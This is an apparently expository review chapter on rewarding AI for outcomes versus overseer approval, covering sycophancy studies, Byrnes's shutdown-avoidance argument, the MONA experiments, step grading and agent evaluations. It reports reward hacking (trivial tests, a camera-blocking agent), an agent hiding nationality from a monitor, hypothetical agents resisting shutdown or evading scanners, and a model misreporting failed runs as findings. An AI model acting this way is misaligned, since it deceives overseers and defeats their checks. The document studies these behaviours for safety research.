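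Shapira and colleagues tested several real reward models on many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models scored 64 responses to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses got the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers suggest penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough to cancel the increase, but this requires software that can reliably detect such agreement.

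They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Ratings gathered by other researchers fit this conjecture only loosely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

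| Data set | Raters | Gap, all claims | Gap when the user's moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | users of an open website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are small and partly justified, since a good chatbot should agree with users who are right. The last column is more worrying for anyone who plans to train on ordinary users' votes. But the data sets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the raters may not be the reason for the difference.

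Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favor agreement. Training a small model with instructions that emphasized these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with instructions that played them down.

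Not all sycophancy comes from ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

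Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, until developers trained them to be assistants. This conflicts with one of Yang and colleagues' tests, in which untuned models gave in more than half the time. Both studies found the behavior in models that had learned only from example answers, so better raters alone would not remove it. The GPT-4o episode is compatible with this. Restoring the earlier version undid the sudden change, but The Decoder notes that this version had problems with sycophancy too.

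### Waiting for real results

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people were assigned to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

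About 95 percent of participants returned for the follow-up, so collecting such feedback is feasible. But one conversation changes a person's life so little that the effect is hard to measure. If good advice raised well-being by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A developer who used well-being as the reward for single conversations would be training mostly on noise.

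Ratings given in the moment are easier to influence than ratings given after the result. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a personal relationship with users with chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over a month of use, and the chatbots did not improve people's psychological or social health.

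Users' ratings sometimes reflect what happened later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers can't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer, but the pattern suggests that most of them didn't mind.

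Anthropic had trained a reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the researchers used it to choose among up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering behavior, the share of disempowering responses neither rose nor fell much.

Ratings fell well below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote, regretted it, and returned to say it didn't sound like them. Other users had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement and acted on it, in some cases by ending a relationship or moving house. Most of them still held the belief, and their ratings were above average. Asking these users for ratings again later would reward the chatbot for the same mistake, unless something other than the chatbot had shown them they were wrong.

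## AI agents: reward for results or for an overseer's approval

An AI agent completes a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. Developers can reward all the steps together based on how the task turned out, or have an overseer (a person, or a model standing in for one) score each step by how promising it looks. The choice matters more for agents than for chatbots that answer one question at a time, because an agent's early steps can interfere with the measurement of its later ones. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

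### The argument for results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model that imitates people can become competent at much of what they do, but new theorems and inventions aren't in the data it imitates, and developers have nearly used up the best data.
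2. Human raters don't remove this limit. They usually score an action before anyone has seen its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgment. A strategy that raters undervalue gets a low reward, so training steers the agent away from it.
3. A measured consequence doesn't depend on anyone's having expected it. An unpopular recipe for a stronger material earns a high reward if the material turns out to be stronger.
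4. The world supplies plenty of measurements to use as rewards, including exam results, profits, resting heart rates and carbon dioxide levels.

They conclude that agents can get past the "impenetrable ceiling" that raters impose if developers use what the chapter calls grounded rewards, which are based on the measured consequences of the agents' actions. People can still provide these rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert's judgment of the recipe would not count as grounded.

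Most of their evidence comes from games. Programs that learned by playing have equaled or beaten people at backgammon, chess, Go, poker and Stratego. One of them, AlphaZero, found new strategies for chess and Go that human players then adopted.

However, games suit the argument unusually well. Winning is what a player wants, so the reward isn't a proxy. The program receives the result of every game and can play millions of them, so luck averages out. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these programs never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They expect today's agents to handle such problems because these agents can act and observe much more widely.

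But more measurements aren't necessarily better ones. The chapter's own list of grounded signals includes cost, visits and likes. Cost and likes have both led to bad results, even when they were accurate measurements of real consequences. Hospital software with cost as its target passed over sick Black patients, and Meta's chatbot learned to keep saying goodbye from hearts, which are a kind of like.

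Training a model on raters' judgments limits how well it can perform, but that limit is higher than the raters' own performance. The model can do better than the raters, as the model of New York's bail judges did, because it leaves out the noise in their judgments. People can also often recognize good work that they couldn't have produced. The limit still exists because neither effect helps with a strategy that raters consistently undervalue.

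### Letting users adjust the reward

An agent that pursued a single measurement would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that users can change. A neural network would combine signals from the environment according to the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. In symbols, the proposal has two levels:

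$$\max_{w}\;F(\pi_w),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t R_w(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the measurements at time $t$, and $R_w$ is the reward network with adjustable settings $w$. The agent learns the behavior $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under those settings, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with that behavior. If a fitness assistant pushes someone to exhaustion and they complain, the outer level reduces the weight on step count and the inner level retrains the assistant. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

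Silver and Sutton think this would also make agents safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. They argue that developers could change the reward at the first signs of human concern, long before that point. They also expect slow physical experiments to limit the pace of AI progress. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in.

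The proposal ranks user satisfaction first, above the measurements. This brings back the problem with the shopping chatbots, whose users were satisfied until they learned what they had bought. The proposal's success would depend on when users gave feedback and how much they knew by then.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind will become very powerful but expects the plan for steering them to fail. Byrnes researches the alignment of such agents full-time and says that nobody else has a good plan either.

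Part of the objection is about the reward itself. If the fitness assistant is rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it is rewarded for the user's hours of sleep, it could drug the user.

The other part is about what the agent learns from the reward. These agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, called a value function. Training brings the estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, and an inventive agent will create new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would reward them for taking the drug, which would feel good, but they act on their learned values instead. A programmer would be alarmed to find an agent protecting itself from its own reward in the same way. Correcting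 the estimate afterward doesn't help if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten the reward.

Silver and Sutton propose solving both problems by noticing the bad behavior and adjusting the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works now. When a game-playing agent learned to score points by driving a burning boat in circles, its programmers could stop it and change the reward. But a sufficiently good planner would treat the programmers' intervention as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

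A small calculation shows how such a motive could arise. Suppose the fitness assistant's routine earns 10 points a day under the original reward. If the user complains, the developer will change the reward, and the retrained assistant will adopt a gentler routine that would earn only 6 points a day under the original reward. If the assistant plans beyond the change and still values outcomes by the original reward, it gains 4 points a day by keeping the user from complaining. Nothing in the two-level formula cancels this incentive, because the inner level maximizes whatever reward is in force.

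The calculation doesn't show that real agents will reason this way. Byrnes's bleakest prediction, that such agents would be indifferent to whether people live or die, applies to agents that learn mostly from experience. People have innate social drives, and language models learn much of their behavior by imitating human text, but an agent trained almost entirely on rewards would have neither influence. Today's leading agents still start as language models, which Byrnes counts as some evidence in their favor, though he notes that bad behavior has increased as developers have added more reinforcement learning. The objection to the reward doesn't depend on any such assumption about the agent's motives, and researchers can test it on current models.

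### Training one step at a time

Google DeepMind researchers tested a method that removes the motive in the calculation above. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer. (The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a_t$, taken in situation $s_t$, that maximizes

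$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected reward from every later step, where $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's estimate:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. Training then works as follows:

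1. The agent takes one step.
2. The overseer estimates how much that step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. The training algorithm adds the estimate to any immediate reward and uses the total to adjust the agent's behavior at that step only.
4. The agent takes its next step, and nothing it earns from then on changes the reward for earlier steps.

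The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns to do so from the overseer's approval of the steps rather than from the plans' results. The table gives invented rewards for an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The grader checks whether each test is correct but not whether the tests cover the whole problem.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for passing them | Total |
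|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Trivial tests | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests because they lead to the higher total. MONA trains the programming step on only the middle column and the test-writing step on only the column before it, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. It would learn to write trivial ones if the grader scored them 0.97, which could easily happen because simple tests are easier to get right.

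Farquhar and colleagues call that failure single-step reward hacking, and MONA doesn't prevent it. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but it does have an incentive to win approval for the current step, even by misleading the overseer. Sycophancy within a single reply would therefore survive. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from the reward, so a model that had picked up long-term aims elsewhere, such as in earlier training, could still pursue them.

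### Three experiments

In every experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards could affect the training of earlier steps.

The first experiment used the programming task in the table. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, wrote up to ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model graded the tests. The researchers ran each training method ten times. Agents trained the ordinary way wrote tests that were correct but too simple, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. They earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

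In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality matched it every time. If the agent was right much more than 70 percent of the time, that would show that the rewritten applications still contained information about nationality.

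Ordinary training produced such scores in this experiment, though the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both methods. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the agent praised the applicant's very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but didn't affect the MONA agent's, which stayed near the best score possible without using nationality.

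An accident in one run suggests that the monitor didn't cause the agent to hide the information. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Still, the result shows that when a monitor flags nothing, that is poor evidence that an agent is following the rules.

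In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The intended solution, pushing in one box, would score 0.90 if it took 10 moves. An agent could instead block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, which would score 1.70 if it took 30 moves. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and finished.

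The researchers also added random noise to the overseer's estimates. MONA then did the intended task less reliably, and the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a number of steps at which the agent performed well without using the hack. The researchers could find that number because they knew what the hack looked like. A developer who couldn't recognize the hack wouldn't know when the agent was looking too far ahead.

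These results are evidence that the method works as designed, but on small problems. The language-model tasks had only two steps, the loan data rewarded discrimination, and the instructions described the programming model as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer can form the estimate by many methods, and some of them allow reward hacking again. Farquhar and colleagues ranked six methods from safest to least safe.

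| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task and approves steps that would help | The agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent doesn't learn steps whose value the overseer can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may count a hack as a success without mentioning it |
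| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the kind of approval in the second row. The researchers then returned to the loan task to test a kind from further down the table. After the agent wrote its summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the accuracy of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, because the fixed copy responded to tone.

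Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about hindsight feedback too, and they recommend judging steps in advance and dealing with sycophancy in other ways. The shopping experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, but seeing the result helps only when the result measures the right thing. The shoppers learned whether the product met their requirement, which was what they cared about. In the loan task, the "right" decision in the data rewarded the discrimination that the designers wanted to prevent.

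### When the overseer cannot see why a step is good

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty learning this move, known as "Move 37." Suppose an expert overseer puts the chance of winning at 55 percent after a normal move and 40 percent after the strange one, when the true chances are 55 and 65 percent. MONA trains the agent to play the normal move, so its chance of winning is 10 percentage points lower than it would be with the strange one. Ordinary training finds the better move after enough games.

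In Go this is purely a loss, because a program can't fake a win. But when the reward might be wrong, a baffling step that earns a high reward could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for making money that discovers it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer, even one who had never thought about compression.

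The overseer could ask the agent to explain a surprising step before scoring it. This would keep the overseer from rejecting some good ideas, but it would also let the agent win approval with a persuasive explanation. Smaller steps are easier to judge, though nobody knows how small they would have to be if the agent were far more capable than its overseer.

MONA can still produce agents that outperform people, because an overseer only has to recognize a useful step, not think of it. But its agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA. They proposed MONA for later systems whose hacks people can't detect, and for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

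### Grading answers and grading steps in mathematics

Researchers had already compared rewarding results with rewarding steps in mathematics, where a solution has both a final answer and visible reasoning. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school problems and found that grading only the final answers led to about as many correct answers as grading the steps, with far less human labeling.

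But a right answer can come from bad reasoning. If a shop has 20 apples, sells 8 and receives 4, it ends up with 16. A solution that says "it sold half of the 8, which leaves 16" gets full marks if only the answer is graded. In the best earlier system, 14.0 percent of the solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning error. Uesato and colleagues reduced that share to 3.4 percent, and also reduced wrong final answers from 16.8 to 12.7 percent. Getting the reasoning right required either step-by-step grades or a learned reward model that behaved as if it had been trained on them.

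*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a larger advantage for step grading on harder competition problems. OpenAI had people label about 800,000 solution steps. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to choose the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each of 500 problems. The step-trained model chose a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the answer-trained model. The most common answer was correct 69.6 percent of the time.

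The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 98 percent give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 50 percent, the score falls to 0.42. A single doubtful step therefore lowers the score a lot, whereas the label "wrong answer" doesn't show where the mistake is. The two models also learned from different sets of solutions, but step grading still did better in a smaller comparison that removed this difference.

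These studies tested which kind of grade produces better mathematics, but they didn't test whether a model might exploit the grader. MONA's experiments show that grading each step isn't enough to prevent this, because the ordinary agents also received a grade for each step and still hacked the reward. Keeping later rewards out of the training of earlier steps prevented the hacking.

### From final answers to checked proofs

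In 2025 the field moved back toward results. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with automatic checks of final answers and programs, plus a reward for using the right format. The model's share of correct answers on a competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this training because it found them vulnerable to reward hacking, and it reported that grading individual steps had not worked well. Silver and Sutton cite this work as a sign that the era of experience has begun.

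A proof can't be graded by its final answer, since the conclusion is known from the start and only the reasoning is in doubt. DeepSeek therefore returned to expert judgment for its next mathematical system, DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek trained a verifier to predict those scores and used it to reward a second model for writing proofs. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score but report an error that isn't there, so another model checked whether the reported errors were real. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a famously hard university mathematics competition.

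The alternative is to write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, had by November 2026 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

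With a proof checker, developers largely don't have to choose between rewarding results and rewarding approval. The checker examines every step, as a careful overseer would, but persuasive style doesn't affect it, and it accepts a valid step even if no expert would have thought it promising. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant and whether the theorem was worth proving.

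### Two models that tie on an index

Most work has no proof checker, but developers can sometimes build something close. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents in small simulated companies with emails, spreadsheets and customer records. It scores agents only on the data they leave behind, not on what they say they did. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the human resources tasks with 43 percent.

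This approach can't grade a chart or a research plan, so other tests use human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test in which evaluators compared AI agents' work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the test first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent.

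The research group Epoch AI has used both automatic and expert grading on the same models. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that this number can hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

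Epoch also grades models on tasks its own staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, so the two were close under expert grading, as they were on the index. An employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it or start again.

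Some of the failures would be hard to catch automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A check that the experiment had run and the report was finished would have passed this work. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

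The next versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the index, where Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent on the staff's rubrics and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

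The 17-point gap is based on one organization's standards and probably on few tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Other tests also rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, despite its weakness in software engineering.

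Expert grading is slow, so developers would like to use models as graders. But Hong found that on Epoch's tasks, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so using them as graders would have rewarded worse work.
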